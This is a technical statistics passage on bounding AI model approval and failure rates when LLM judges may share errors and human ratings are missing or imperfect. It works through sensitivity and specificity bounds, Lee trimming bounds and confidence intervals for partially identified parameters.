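When human ratings are scarce, a developer can have several AI judges score every output, but the judges may all agree and still be wrong. Suppose that five judges agree on every output and give 80% of them a yes. If they all recognize what people approve of, the approval rate is 80%. But they might instead all give a yes to any polite, well-formatted reply, even though politeness and formatting are unrelated to approval. They would then give a yes to 80% of approved outputs and 80% of disapproved ones, so the approval rate could be anything.

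Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove this for any number of judges and any number of prompts. Let P(v) be the share of outputs that receive a particular pattern of answers v, such as yes from the first three judges and no from the other two. Let P₁(v) and P₀(v) be the corresponding shares among approved and disapproved outputs. Then

P(v) = θP₁(v) + (1 − θ)P₀(v).

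The records give only the left-hand side of the equation. Setting P₁ and P₀ both equal to P satisfies it for every θ from 0 to 1, so the identified set is that whole range. Adding a sixth judge would make the patterns longer but would not change the argument.

Assuming that judges are better than useless does not help unless the analyst says by how much. For example, the analyst might assume that approved outputs receive at least as many yeses on average as disapproved ones. This still allows the two averages to be equal, so every approval rate remains possible. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer also show that if a method's 95% confidence interval must be valid however uninformative the judges are, it has to run from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

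The shadow-variable method avoided this problem by taking the judge's error rates from human verdicts. Agreement among judges provides no such outside evidence.

Statisticians have long used a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 to estimate raters' error rates without knowing the true answers. It usually assumes that raters' errors are independent once the truth is known. Under that assumption, two raters can agree more often than chance only if both are responding to the truth, so the pattern of agreement shows how accurate each rater is. In the example above, politeness also contributes to agreement, so the method would count their shared bias as accuracy.

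Chen, Rambachan and Tamer drop the independence assumption because language models share training text, benchmarks, synthetic data and alignment procedures. Developers also train some models on the outputs of others. Two such models can easily make the same mistake on the same output.

### Bounds from minimum accuracy

An analyst can narrow the range by setting minimums for a judge's sensitivity and specificity, ideally from a sample of outputs with adjudicated verdicts. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is at least A and its specificity is at least B, and let r be the share of outputs that the judge marks as approved.

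Truly approved outputs make up a share θ of the total, and the judge marks at least a share A of them approved. These marks alone cannot exceed r, so Aθ ≤ r, or

θ ≤ r/A.

Likewise, the judge marks at least a share B of the truly disapproved outputs disapproved, so B(1 − θ) ≤ 1 − r, or

θ ≥ 1 − (1 − r)/B.

The true approval rate reaches the upper bound if the judge misses as many good outputs as the minimum rates allow and never approves a bad one. It reaches the lower bound if the judge approves as many bad outputs as allowed and never misses a good one. Both cases are possible, so the bounds are sharp for a yes/no judge. If both minimum rates are 90% and the judge approves 80% of outputs, the true approval rate lies between 77.8% and 88.9%.

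Each inequality involves only one judge. With several judges, the analyst calculates a range for each and keeps the values that all the ranges share. This works even if the judges make all their mistakes on the same outputs.

A judge that gives graded scores can narrow the range further, because the distribution of its scores contains more information than their average. In a simulation, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer scored each item by the share of yes answers one model gave to five versions of the same question, which averaged 0.568. They assumed that the average score was at least 0.7 for positive items and at most 0.3 for negative ones. With only the overall average, the share of positive items could be anywhere from 0.383 to 0.812. With the full distribution, the range narrowed to 0.479 to 0.784. The true share was 0.65.

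To see where the gain comes from, suppose only 40% of the items were positive. The other 60% would then need an average score of at most 0.3, but even the lowest-scoring 60% in the simulation averaged about 0.35. So 40% is impossible, although the overall average alone would allow it.

### The toxicity illustration

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer applied the bounds to a dataset of responses that humans and AI judges had labelled toxic or not toxic. Experts had reviewed 1,000 of the responses and found 65.0% toxic, so the researchers could check each range against the true rate. Sensitivity is the share of toxic responses that an annotator marked toxic, and specificity is the share of non-toxic responses that the annotator marked not toxic. The ranges for the human raters come from applying the same formula to their published rates.

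| Annotator | Share marked toxic | Sensitivity | Specificity | Range for the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 0.536 | 0.786 | 0.929 | 0.501–0.682 |
| Human 2 | 0.627 | 0.857 | 0.800 | 0.534–0.732 |
| Human 3 | 0.601 | 0.852 | 0.866 | 0.539–0.705 |
| GPT-4 | 0.562 | 0.795 | 0.871 | 0.497–0.707 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.483 | 0.662 | 0.849 | 0.391–0.730 |
| Claude-2 | 0.272 | 0.345 | 0.863 | 0.156–0.789 |

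The three human raters missed 21%, 14% and 15% of the toxic responses and wrongly flagged 7%, 20% and 13% of the non-toxic ones. All three marked too few responses toxic overall, and the first rater's share was more than 11 points below the true share. A developer who relied on that rater alone would have made an error larger than the sampling margin of about three points for 1,000 responses.

The AI judges in this table all date from 2023, so their accuracy figures are only of historical interest, but the ranges still depend on accuracy in the same way.

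Combining the three AI judges gives a range of 0.497 to 0.707, the same range as GPT-4 alone. The two weaker judges don't narrow it because GPT-4 sets both limits. A linear program that also used the pattern of agreement between the judges gave the same range. Replacing Claude-2 with a more accurate judge would have helped the developer more than adding another judge like it.

The range widens from 21 to 38 percentage points if the developer stores only the number of judges who called each response toxic. The analyst then knows the judges' average share of positive answers, 0.439, but not each judge's own share. With their average sensitivity of 0.601 and average specificity of 0.861, the formula gives 0.348 to 0.731. The range is wider because averaging mixes GPT-4's useful answers with Claude-2's poor ones.

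These calculations treat the accuracy rates observed in the sample as exact minimums. To be more cautious, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer replaced them with lower confidence limits, set so that all six rates would be at or above their limits together with at least 95% probability. GPT-4's minimum sensitivity fell from 0.795 to 0.755 and its minimum specificity from 0.871 to 0.823. The range widened to 0.468–0.744. They note that a fully rigorous analysis would use separate samples to estimate the accuracy rates and to measure the share marked toxic.

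In the same data, the AI judges' errors were far from independent. If they had been independent, the three judges would have all missed the same toxic response 4.5% of the time (0.205 × 0.338 × 0.655), but they did so 14.2% of the time. They would have all wrongly flagged the same non-toxic response about 0.3% of the time, but they did so 4.3% of the time. Shared training may explain some of this, though some responses may be hard for any judge.

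The dataset also included a training set of 28,194 responses, for which only the vote counts were available. Applying the average accuracy rates from the 1,000 adjudicated responses gives a range of 0.554 to 1, but those rates may not carry over. The three judges unanimously flagged 44% of the training responses, whereas in the adjudicated sample they unanimously flagged only 26% of the toxic responses and 4% of the others. No mixture of 26% and 4% can produce 44%, so the judges must have behaved differently on the training set. The vote counts are not enough to tell whether they were more sensitive there, which would leave the range valid, or less specific, which could make it wrong.

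### Errors and missing ratings together

In the rating panel, 100 of the 1,000 outputs have no rating, and some of the other 900 ratings may be wrong. Suppose the raters' sensitivity and specificity are both at least 0.9.

The raters marked 720 outputs approved, so at most 720/0.9 = 800 of the rated outputs deserve approval. They marked 180 disapproved, so at most 180/0.9 = 200 deserve disapproval, and at least 700 of the 900 rated outputs deserve approval. The 100 unrated outputs could all deserve disapproval or all deserve approval. The approval rate across all 1,000 outputs is therefore between 0.70 and 0.90, compared with worst-case bounds of 0.72 and 0.82 when every rating is correct.

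The general formula is

p[1 − (1 − a)/B] ≤ θ ≤ pa/A + 1 − p,

where a is now the share of ratings that are positive, right or wrong. If a/A exceeds 1, the upper bound is 1.

Possible errors lower the bottom of the range by 2 points but raise the top by 8, because the raters approved of most outputs. Up to 80 of their 180 disapprovals could be mistakes, since 80 is a tenth of the 800 outputs that would then be truly approved. At most 20 of their 720 approvals could be mistakes, since 20 is a tenth of the 200 that would then be truly disapproved. For a model that people mostly disapprove of, errors would lower the bottom more than they raise the top.

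The range grows quickly as the minimum accuracy falls.

| Minimum sensitivity and specificity | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72–0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.711–0.858 |
| 0.9 | 0.70–0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.675–1 |

The human toxicity raters had sensitivities from 0.79 to 0.86. If the panel's sensitivity could be as low as 0.79, there would be no useful upper bound on the approval rate. The claim that approval is below 85%, which holds if every verdict is correct, fails even with a minimum sensitivity of 0.9. The majority claim is much more secure, because it fails only if specificity could be as low as 0.45, which would mean that raters approved more than half of the outputs that deserved disapproval.

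Recording errors make little difference to the feedback button's worst-case bounds. Even if one click in ten could be wrong among users who approve and among users who disapprove, the range would grow only from 0.028–0.988 to 0.027–0.991, because almost all of its width comes from the 96,000 unrated conversations. Errors matter more once the analyst limits the response ratio. With k between 1/5 and 5, the same errors widen the range from 0.318–0.921 to 0.286–0.946.

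*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) combined the two problems in this way to estimate how many people had COVID-19 early in the pandemic. Only some people had taken a test, those people were probably more likely to be infected, and the tests missed some infections. Stoye assumed that specificity was perfect and sensitivity lay between 0.7 and 0.95. He then narrowed the range of possible infection rates by assuming that infected people were at least as likely to take a test as uninfected people. The panel's developer could likewise assume that raters were at least as likely to return a verdict on an output that deserved disapproval as on one that deserved approval. With a minimum accuracy of 0.9, this would raise the lower bound on the approval rate from 0.70 to 0.778.

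Stoye also explains why an analyst should put bounds on sensitivity and specificity instead of on the negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct. Manski and Molinari had assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative COVID-19 tests were correct. This implies that at least 10% of the people who tested negative were infected, even if nobody tested positive. If 10% of tests were positive, it would also imply a sensitivity between 0.22 and 0.53, far below any range Stoye considered plausible.

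The same mistake is easy to make with ratings. Whether "at least 80% of our raters' disapprovals are right" is true depends on the model as well as the raters. Raters with sensitivity and specificity of exactly 0.9 would be wrong in 10% of their disapprovals if half of all outputs deserved approval, and in 68% if 95% did. A developer who measured the share of correct disapprovals on an old model and applied it to a much better one would therefore get the wrong range, even if the raters were just as careful as before.

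Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires a reference verdict, which can also be wrong. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) examines medical tests whose accuracy researchers have measured against another imperfect test. The data then give only a set of possible sensitivities and specificities, so the prevalence of the disease is only partially identified. Sensitivity and specificity are also linked, and treating them as separate ranges makes the bounds on prevalence needlessly wide. The developer has the same problem if a senior rater adjudicates the panel's verdicts and sometimes errs, and a minimum of 0.9 measured against that person's verdicts may be too high.

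### Turning accuracy limits into one estimate

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses limits on a judge's accuracy to produce a single estimate of a model's failure rate instead of a range. The failure rate is one minus the approval rate if a failure is an output that deserves disapproval. The method, constrained maximum likelihood estimation, uses a small sample with both human and AI labels and a much larger one with only AI labels.

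Let φ be the failure rate, h the share of failures that the judge flags, and f the share of successes that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags a share

r = fφ̄ + hφ, with φ̄ = 1 − φ,

of all outputs. For any values of φ, h and f, the analyst can calculate how probable the observed labels would be. This probability, the likelihood, has one part for the outputs with both labels and another for the outputs with only the judge's. The estimate is the φ from the combination that makes the likelihood largest, with h and f confined to set intervals.

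Shen and colleagues build those intervals from the human-labelled sample, so the intervals narrow as human labels are added. If the judge flagged 8 of 10 human-labelled failures, the interval for h would run from about 0.60 to 0.88. If it flagged 80 of 100, the interval would be about 0.75 to 0.84.

The algorithm needs human labels to get a single answer. The judge-only labels depend on φ, h and f only through r, and many combinations give the same r. Without human labels, every failure rate within the corresponding bounds would fit the data equally well, and the algorithm's answer would depend on where its search began. Randomly chosen human labels point identify the failure rate even without the judge, and the accuracy limits then reduce random error.

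Shen and colleagues tested their method on the SafeRLHF dataset by estimating how often Alpaca-7B produced unsafe replies, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. The method reduced the average squared error by around 9% compared with the best existing methods. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and set separate accuracy limits for each group reduced it by more than 30% when human labels were scarce. On a dataset of toxic comments, the two versions' largest reductions were about 9% and 23%, respectively.

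The reduction comes with some bias if the limits are wrong. Shen and colleagues analysed the simpler case where the analyst fixes h and f at single values. If those values are wrong, the random error shrinks as the samples grow but the bias remains, so a method without the constraints eventually does better. When failures are rare, a mistake in f produces more bias than an equally large mistake in h. At a failure rate of 10%, it produces nine times as much, because there are nine times as many successes for the judge to flag wrongly as there are failures.

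They acknowledge that their analysis does not cover the intervals they use in practice. It also does not account for using the same human labels to set the limits and then to estimate the failure rate. Under the method's own assumptions, each interval has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, so the probability that both do is only about 56%. Intervals this narrow may be a good choice for reducing average error, but an analyst who put their limits into the bounds above would often get too narrow a range. The cautious limits in the toxicity illustration are better suited to bounds.

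Like prediction-powered inference, the method needs human labels on a random sample of outputs. The feedback-button ratings are not a random sample, and the panel's 900 returned verdicts may not be one either.

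## Comparing the approval of two models

A developer choosing between two models needs to know which has the higher approval rate, but may not need to know either rate exactly. Suppose the same panel rates 880 of a second model's 1,000 outputs and approves 616, or 70% of those it rated. If we again assume that every recorded rating is correct, the second model's approval rate lies between 0.616 and 0.736, while the first model's lies between 0.72 and 0.82.

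### Why the widths add

Let the subscripts 1 and 2 on θ, p, a and k stand for the two models. The gap θ₁ − θ₂ is smallest if raters would disapprove of all 100 of the first model's unrated outputs and approve of all 120 of the second's. It is then 0.72 − 0.736 = −0.016. The opposite extreme gives 0.82 − 0.616 = 0.204. In general,

p₁a₁ − (p₂a₂ + 1 − p₂) ≤ θ₁ − θ₂ ≤ (p₁a₁ + 1 − p₁) − p₂a₂.

This interval is as wide as the two models' separate intervals combined, (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂), or 22 points. The widths add because nothing in the records links one model's missing verdicts to the other's, so one model's could all be approvals while the other's are all disapprovals. The bounds are sharp for the same reason.

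Subtracting one model's lower bound from the other's gives 0.104, and subtracting the upper bounds in the same order gives 0.084. Interpreting these differences as a lead of 8 to 10 points assumes that raters would either approve of every unrated output from both models or disapprove of every one.

The first model leads by ten points among rated outputs, 80% to 70%, yet the bounds don't settle which model is ahead. To prove that the first is ahead, the records must satisfy

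p₁a₁ + p₂(1 − a₂) > 1.

The bounds show that the first model has the higher approval rate only if its positive ratings and the second model's negative ratings, each as a share of all that model's outputs, add up to more than 100%. In the panel they add up to 72% + 26.4% = 98.4%, so the second model could still be ahead. For that to happen, raters would have to approve of at least 105 of the second model's 120 unrated outputs and at most 15 of the first model's 100. Few people would find that likely, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the unrated outputs.

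Ratings from feedback buttons fall far short of this condition. Suppose a second chatbot also has 100,000 conversations and 4,000 ratings, 2,400 of them positive. Its dashboard shows 60% approval, compared with 70% for the first chatbot, but the bounds on the gap (first minus second) run from −0.956 to 0.964.

In 2000, Horowitz and Manski extended their worst-case bounds to randomized experiments with missing outcomes. Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, applied them to an experiment on Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. He wanted to know whether the programme raised hourly wages, but he could observe wages only for people with jobs, and about 40% had no job four years after random assignment. The bounds on the programme's effect ranged from cutting wages by more than half to more than doubling them. Lee notes that the approach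 can be more useful for yes-or-no outcomes, where a missing value can't be very far from an observed one.

### What a shared response ratio settles

The odds formula from earlier applies to each model separately. If the response ratio k is the same for both, it cancels when one equation is divided by the other:

odds(θ₁)/odds(θ₂) = odds(a₁)/odds(a₂).

For the panel, the right-hand side is 4/2.33, or 1.71. The first model's odds of approval are 1.71 times the second's for any value of k, so the first model has the higher approval rate. This holds whether annoyed or delighted people rate more often, as long as the tendency is equally strong for both models.

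The size of the gap still depends on k. The two chatbots' dashboards show approval rates ten points apart. If disapproving users are five times as likely to click as approving users, the actual approval rates are 92.1% and 88.2%, a gap of 3.9 points. If approving users are five times as likely to click, the actual rates are 31.8% and 23.1%, a gap of 8.7 points. The gap can't exceed 11 points if k is the same for both chatbots.

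| Assumption | Gap, rating panel | Gap, feedback buttons |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.016 to 0.204 | −0.956 to 0.964 |
| k at least 1 for both models | 0.064 to 0.120 | −0.284 to 0.388 |
| k at most 1 for both models | 0.020 to 0.184 | −0.572 to 0.676 |
| Same k for both models | 0.093 to 0.117 | 0.007 to 0.110 |

The panel's ranking holds if approval affects the chance of returning a rating in the same direction for both models, whether raters respond more often when they approve or when they disapprove. With 4% of conversations rated, this assumption isn't enough to determine the ranking, but it is enough to assume that the ratio of the response rate among approvals to the response rate among disapprovals is the same for both models.

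The two models may still differ in how many people rate them. If larger buttons double the second chatbot's click rate among both approving and disapproving users, k and the conclusion stay the same.

Epidemiologists know this result from studies that relate an exposure, such as smoking, to a disease, though Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, describe it as somewhat neglected. Here the model is the exposure and approval is the outcome. If the chance of a missing record depends only on the outcome, the complete records still give the right odds ratio, but *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* warns that they generally give the wrong difference. The same paper warns that the odds ratio is generally biased when missingness depends on both the outcome and the exposure, as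 it would if the two models' response ratios differed.

Clinical researchers often describe missing outcomes with another ratio, which can lead to a different answer. *How robust are findings of pairwise and network meta-analysis* defines it, for each arm of a trial, as the odds of the outcome among missing participants divided by the odds among observed ones. For approval this is odds(u)/odds(a). Two models can change order even if this ratio is the same for both. Suppose raters return verdicts on 90% of one model's outputs and approve 80% of those, but return verdicts on only 10% of a rival's and approve 70%. If the odds of approval are ten times as high among the unrated outputs of both, the approval rates are about 82% and 93%. The rival's rate is higher because far more of its outputs are unrated, and people approve of unrated outputs more often in this example. An analyst who assumes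 that missing ratings are similar for both models therefore has to specify which ratio is the same.

### When the two ratios differ

If the models have different response ratios, the first is ahead as long as

k₂/k₁ < odds(a₁)/odds(a₂).

The right-hand side is the breakdown value for the ranking. It is 1.71 for the panel and 1.56 for the chatbots.

Two ordinary differences between the chatbots could together push k₂/k₁ above 1.56. Suppose the second chatbot's bad code stops with an error message, while the first chatbot's bad code runs but does less than the user asked. Users may disapprove of both, but an error message is harder to ignore and so more likely to prompt a thumbs-down, which raises k₂. Suppose also that the first chatbot ends its replies by warmly asking whether they helped. This prompts satisfied users to click thumbs-up, which lowers k₁. If the ratios would otherwise be equal,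 raising k₂ by a quarter and lowering k₁ by a fifth gives k₂/k₁ = 1.5625, just enough to put the second chatbot ahead even though its dashboard rate is ten points lower.

The ratios can also differ when users' clicking habits are identical, as with the broadly liked and niche models described earlier. A shared k is therefore a stronger assumption than shared habits, because the mix of strong and mild opinions among approving users, and among disapproving users, must also give the same ratio for both models.

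*Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* examines the same problem in health data. Researchers often turn a continuous measurement into a yes or no, but the measurement itself may affect who has a record. The complete records then give a biased odds ratio, even if the exposure does not change how the measurement affects missingness. In the paper's calculations, the bias was very small when the measurement only weakly affected missingness, and grew as that effect became stronger and more data were missing. This is a concern for feedback buttons, where strong feelings may greatly increase the chance of a click and most verdicts are missing.

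The panel's ranking is much harder to overturn. The panel rated a high share of each model's outputs, which limits both response ratios, and reversing the order requires k₁ below about 0.70 and k₂ above about 1.10. Raters would have to be more likely to submit a rating when they approved of an output than when they disapproved for the first model, and less likely for the second. This could happen if the first model's failures were long, confusing replies that raters skipped, while the second model's were short, obvious mistakes that they rejected immediately. The developer can check for this by reading the 220 unrated outputs.

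### Lee's trimming bounds

Lee found a way to narrow the bounds in a randomized experiment without limiting k. Suppose the developer has 2,000 prompts, each with an assigned rater, and randomly sends half the prompts to each model. For each prompt, the rater might return a verdict on both models' replies if shown them, on only one, or on neither. The developer can observe only whether the rater returns a verdict on the reply from the model that received the prompt.

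Lee's main assumption, monotonicity, is that switching from one model to the other can add ratings or remove them, but not both. Here, any rater who would rate the second model's reply would also rate the first's. Random assignment makes the two sets of prompts comparable, so the shares of prompts rated for the two models give the size of each group, apart from sampling error.

| Rater would return a verdict on | Share of prompts |
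|---|---|
| Both models' replies | 88% |
| Only the first model's reply | 2% |
| Only the second model's reply | 0% (assumed) |
| Neither reply | 10% |

All 880 of the second model's ratings come from prompts where the rater would rate either reply, so its approval in that group is 616/880, or 70%. The first model's 900 ratings include about 880 from the same group and about 20 from prompts where the rater would rate only the first model's reply. The developer can't tell which 20 those are, but can consider the two extremes, where all 20 are approvals or none are.

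Removing 20 approvals leaves 700 approvals out of 880 ratings, or 79.5%, while removing 20 disapprovals leaves 720 out of 880, or 81.8%. The first model's lead is therefore between 9.5 and 11.8 percentage points in the group where raters would rate both models' replies. With more finely graded scores, the analyst removes the highest scores for one bound and the lowest for the other. Tied scores don't affect the bounds, because removing any 20 approvals gives the same rate.

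In general, the share to trim is (p₁ − p₂)/p₁, which here is 2.2% of the first model's ratings. If the second model had the higher rated share and the assumption were reversed, the analyst would trim its ratings instead. Tauchmann, who implemented the method in Stata, notes that the calculation needs only one ordinary average and two trimmed ones. For comparisons of more than two models, *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) extends the method and takes the lowest rated share as the share of cases that have a rating under every model.

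The width now depends on the difference between the two rated shares, not on how many verdicts are missing overall. In the Job Corps experiment, about 61% of people offered the programme had a wage to record after four years, compared with 57% of the control group. Lee trimmed 6.8% of the wages in the programme group. The resulting bounds on the wage effect ran from a fall of about 2% to a rise of about 10%. On the logarithmic scale he used, they were one-fourteenth as wide as the worst-case bounds.

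If the rated shares are equal, then under monotonicity there is nothing to trim, and the raw gap is correct for this group. But a small difference in rated shares could be due to chance, as could the panel's two-point difference in samples of 1,000. Lee recommends also reporting the untrimmed comparison when the trimming share is close to zero.

Recorded features can narrow trimming bounds, although they could not narrow the worst-case bounds on a single approval rate. Suppose raters approved all 720 of the first model's rated replies to easy prompts and none of its 180 rated replies to hard ones. Without using difficulty, the analyst might remove 20 approvals or 20 disapprovals. If the trimming share is 2.2% within each type of prompt, the analyst must remove 16 replies to easy prompts and 4 to hard ones. That leaves 704 approvals out of 880, so both bounds equal 80%. Real features predict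 verdicts less well, so they narrow the bounds less. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) uses machine learning to draw on many features at once.

### A narrower question

The trimming bounds describe only the prompts where raters would rate both models' replies. They exclude the 10% of prompts where raters would rate neither reply and the 2% where raters would rate only the first model's. For all outputs, assuming monotonicity doesn't narrow the bounds of −0.016 to 0.204, because it doesn't restrict what people think of the unrated replies.

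Whether the narrower group is the right one depends on the decision. Lee had good reason to study people who would have had a job with or without the programme, since he wanted to separate higher wages from increased employment. But a chatbot reply that nobody rated still reached a user, and a developer choosing a model for everyone cares about that user's opinion too. The restriction is much more serious for feedback buttons. Because both chatbots have a 4% rated share, the trimming method would give a lead of exactly ten points under random assignment and monotonicity, but only for the 4% of conversations that users would rate whichever chatbot they used.

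Monotonicity is also hard to believe for feedback buttons. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) notes that the assumption requires every subject to respond in the same direction. But one user may click only when annoyed and another only when delighted. If the first chatbot delights both users and the second annoys both, the user who clicks when annoyed rates only the second chatbot, and the other user rates only the first. The two rated shares can then be equal even if no user would rate both chatbots. Similarly, the panel's two-point difference might combine 5% of prompts where raters would rate only the first model's reply with 3% where they would rate only the second's.

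The ratings, the assignments and the record of who responded can't establish that monotonicity holds. When the two arms have equal rated shares, Lee describes a limited check that compares the recorded features of the rated cases in each arm. A difference would be evidence against monotonicity, but the check can't detect a violation if the people who respond only in one arm have the same features as those who respond only in the other. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, replaces monotonicity with a probabilistic version because it is sometimes unclear whether monotonicity holds.

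The panel rated enough of both models' replies to allow bounds without assuming monotonicity. Lee credits this approach to Zhang and Rubin (2003) and explains that it gives useful bounds only if the two rated shares add up to more than 100%. Raters left 10% of the first model's replies unrated, so they would rate only the second model's reply on at most 10% of prompts, and both replies on at least 78%. In the worst case, the analyst trims 120 of the first model's ratings and 100 of the second's, leaving 780 of each. The approval gap on prompts where raters would rate both replies could then be anywhere from −0.021 to 0.262, a wider interval than the worst-case one for all outputs.

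The ranking in this group still holds under a considerable departure from monotonicity. The first model stays ahead unless raters would rate only the second model's reply on more than 8.4% of prompts, and given the records, that share can be at most 10%. A developer who doubts that the share could exceed 3% or 4% can conclude that the first model is ahead on prompts where raters would rate both replies.

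## Adding sampling error to the bounds

The panel's bounds of 0.72 and 0.82 come from a random sample of 1,000 outputs, and another sample would give slightly different ones. Each bound is a share of the sampled outputs, and a share s of n independently drawn outputs has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n), so the panel's standard errors are

√(0.72 × 0.28/1,000) = 0.0142 and √(0.82 × 0.18/1,000) = 0.0121.

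For the feedback button, the same formula gives standard errors of about 0.0005 for the lower bound and 0.0003 for the upper, which are negligible compared with the 0.96 distance between the bounds. If the developer only wants the approval rate for that month, the 100,000 conversations are the whole population and the bounds have no sampling error.

### Covering the whole range or only the true rate

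An analyst who allows for sampling error must first choose between two kinds of confidence interval. One contains the whole identified set, from the true lower bound to the true upper bound, in 95% of samples. The other contains the true approval rate in at least 95% of samples, wherever in the set that rate lies. Horowitz and Manski (2000) proposed intervals for the whole set. *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) introduced intervals for the true rate and showed that they can be shorter.

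To cover the whole set, the analyst subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the panel's lower bound and adds 1.96 standard errors to its upper bound, which gives 0.692 to 0.844. This interval misses part of the set if the lower estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors too high or the upper estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors too low. Each error has a probability of 2.5%, for a total risk of 5%.

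If the interval needs to cover only the approval rate, the analyst can use a smaller margin of error, because the bounds are ten points apart and the rate can't be close to both. If the rate equals the lower bound, the interval could miss it because the lower estimate is too high. For the interval's upper end to fall below the rate, the upper estimate would have to be more than ten points too low, an error of over eight standard errors. The analyst can ignore that possibility and allow the full 5% risk on one side, which requires only 1.645 standard errors. The resulting interval is 0.697 to 0.840.

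An interval that covers the whole set also covers the rate, so the wider interval works for either purpose. Imbens and Manski say the choice depends on the application. A developer who needs to know whether the approval rate exceeds a threshold can use the shorter interval. The wider one is better for a published range because readers will add their own assumptions, and one may place the rate near the lower bound while another places it near the upper.

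### The critical value

Extending each bound by 1.645 standard errors gives too little coverage when the bounds are close together. If they coincide, an error in either direction can make the interval miss the true rate, so coverage is only 90%. The rule can also make the interval narrower when data are missing. If raters returned all 1,000 verdicts and approved 80%, the usual 95% interval would be 5.0 points wide. If one verdict were missing, the analyst would switch from 1.96 to 1.645 standard errors, and the interval would shrink to 4.3 points.

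Imbens and Manski avoid this by making the number of standard errors, C, depend on the distance between the bounds. Let Δ be the estimated distance and s the larger of the two standard errors. Then C solves

Φ(C + Δ/s) − Φ(−C) = 0.95,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose again that the true rate equals the lower bound. Φ(−C) is the probability that the lower estimate is more than C standard errors too high. For the whole interval to fall below the true rate, the upper estimate would have to be too low by Δ plus C standard errors, and Φ(C + Δ/s) is the probability that this does not happen. The same equation applies when the true rate equals the upper bound.

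| Distance between the bounds, in standard errors | C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 1.65 |

The critical value C falls quickly as the bounds move apart. If only 13 of the 1,000 outputs had no rating and raters approved 80% of the rest, the bounds would be about one standard error apart and C would be 1.68. The panel's bounds are about seven standard errors apart, and C is 1.645 to three decimal places.

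### When the bounds nearly meet

In *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, a 2007 draft of an article published in 2009, Stoye found a hidden assumption in this method. The method assumes that as the true distance between the bounds shrinks to zero, the estimate of that distance becomes much more precise than the estimates of the bounds.

Missing ratings satisfy this assumption. The distance between the bounds is the unrated share. If raters would rate every output, that share is exactly zero in any sample. With 13 of 1,000 ratings missing, the distance has a standard error of 0.0036, compared with about 0.013 for each bound. The Imbens–Manski interval is therefore valid for the panel.

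The assumption can fail when the two bounds come from separate data. Suppose a developer tells 500 raters that it hopes they will approve of an output and tells another 500 that it hopes they won't. The developer uses the discouraged group's approval rate as the lower bound on approval without any hint, and the encouraged group's rate as the upper bound. If the hints have little effect, chance could produce 81% approval in the discouraged group and 79% in the encouraged one, which would put the estimated lower bound above the upper.

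In Stoye's correction, the analyst treats any estimated distance between the bounds below a small threshold as zero when calculating the critical values, which makes the interval more conservative. The analyst also calculates a separate critical value for each bound, allowing for the correlation between their errors. The resulting interval can be wider than necessary when the bounds are close, and the analyst has to choose the threshold. If the estimated lower bound is far above the estimated upper bound, the interval is empty, which is evidence against the assumption behind the bounds.

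A very short interval can be more misleading than an empty one, because it looks precise even though an assumption may be false. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2020) offers an alternative that needs no threshold. When the two estimates are independent, the analyst calculates one interval by extending the bounds outward by 1.645 standard errors and another by taking a weighted average of the bounds plus or minus 1.96 of its own standard errors, then reports every value that falls in either interval. For the raters who received hints, the first interval is 0.781 to 0.820 and the second is 0.775 to 0.825, so the analyst reports the second, which contains the first. If the assumption about hints is wrong, this interval covers a compromise between the two bounds, which Stoye concedes may have no clear meaning.

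An analyst can tell which method applies before collecting any data. Stoye recommends checking whether the estimated upper bound could ever fall below the estimated lower bound. This can't happen with ordinary missing-data bounds, so the Imbens–Manski interval is enough for them.

### Why stronger assumptions make sampling error matter more

Sampling error hardly affects the feedback button's worst-case bounds, but it matters more once an assumption narrows them. The next table gives 95% intervals for the approval rate, assuming the conversations are independent draws. The strong judge, described earlier, gives a yes to 80% of approved conversations and 30% of disapproved ones. The weak judge gives a yes to 60% and 50%, respectively.

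| Assumption | Without sampling error | With sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.028–0.988 | 0.027–0.989 |
| k between 1/5 and 5 | 0.318–0.921 | 0.306–0.925 |
| k = 1 | 0.70 | 0.686–0.714 |
| Exclusion, strong judge | 0.796 | 0.771–0.821 |
| Exclusion, weak judge | 0.796 | 0.643–0.949 |

The weak judge's interval is about six times as wide as the strong judge's. The weak judge's two yes rates differ by only 0.10, and the calculation divides by that difference, so small errors in the estimated rates become large errors in the approval rate.

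Breakdown values have sampling error too. The first chatbot stays ahead of the second as long as the second's response ratio is less than 1.56 times the first's. With 4,000 ratings for each chatbot, the 95% interval for this breakdown value is 1.42 to 1.71. The panel's breakdown value of 1.71 has a wider interval, 1.38 to 2.13, because it comes from fewer ratings.

### Why the bootstrap fails for linear programs

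When no convenient formula for a standard error exists, analysts often use the bootstrap. They draw outputs from the data with replacement to create many samples the size of the original, recalculate the estimate for each sample, and measure sampling error by how much the estimates vary. This works for the panel's worst-case bounds, which are simple shares, but it can fail when a bound is the largest or smallest of several estimates.

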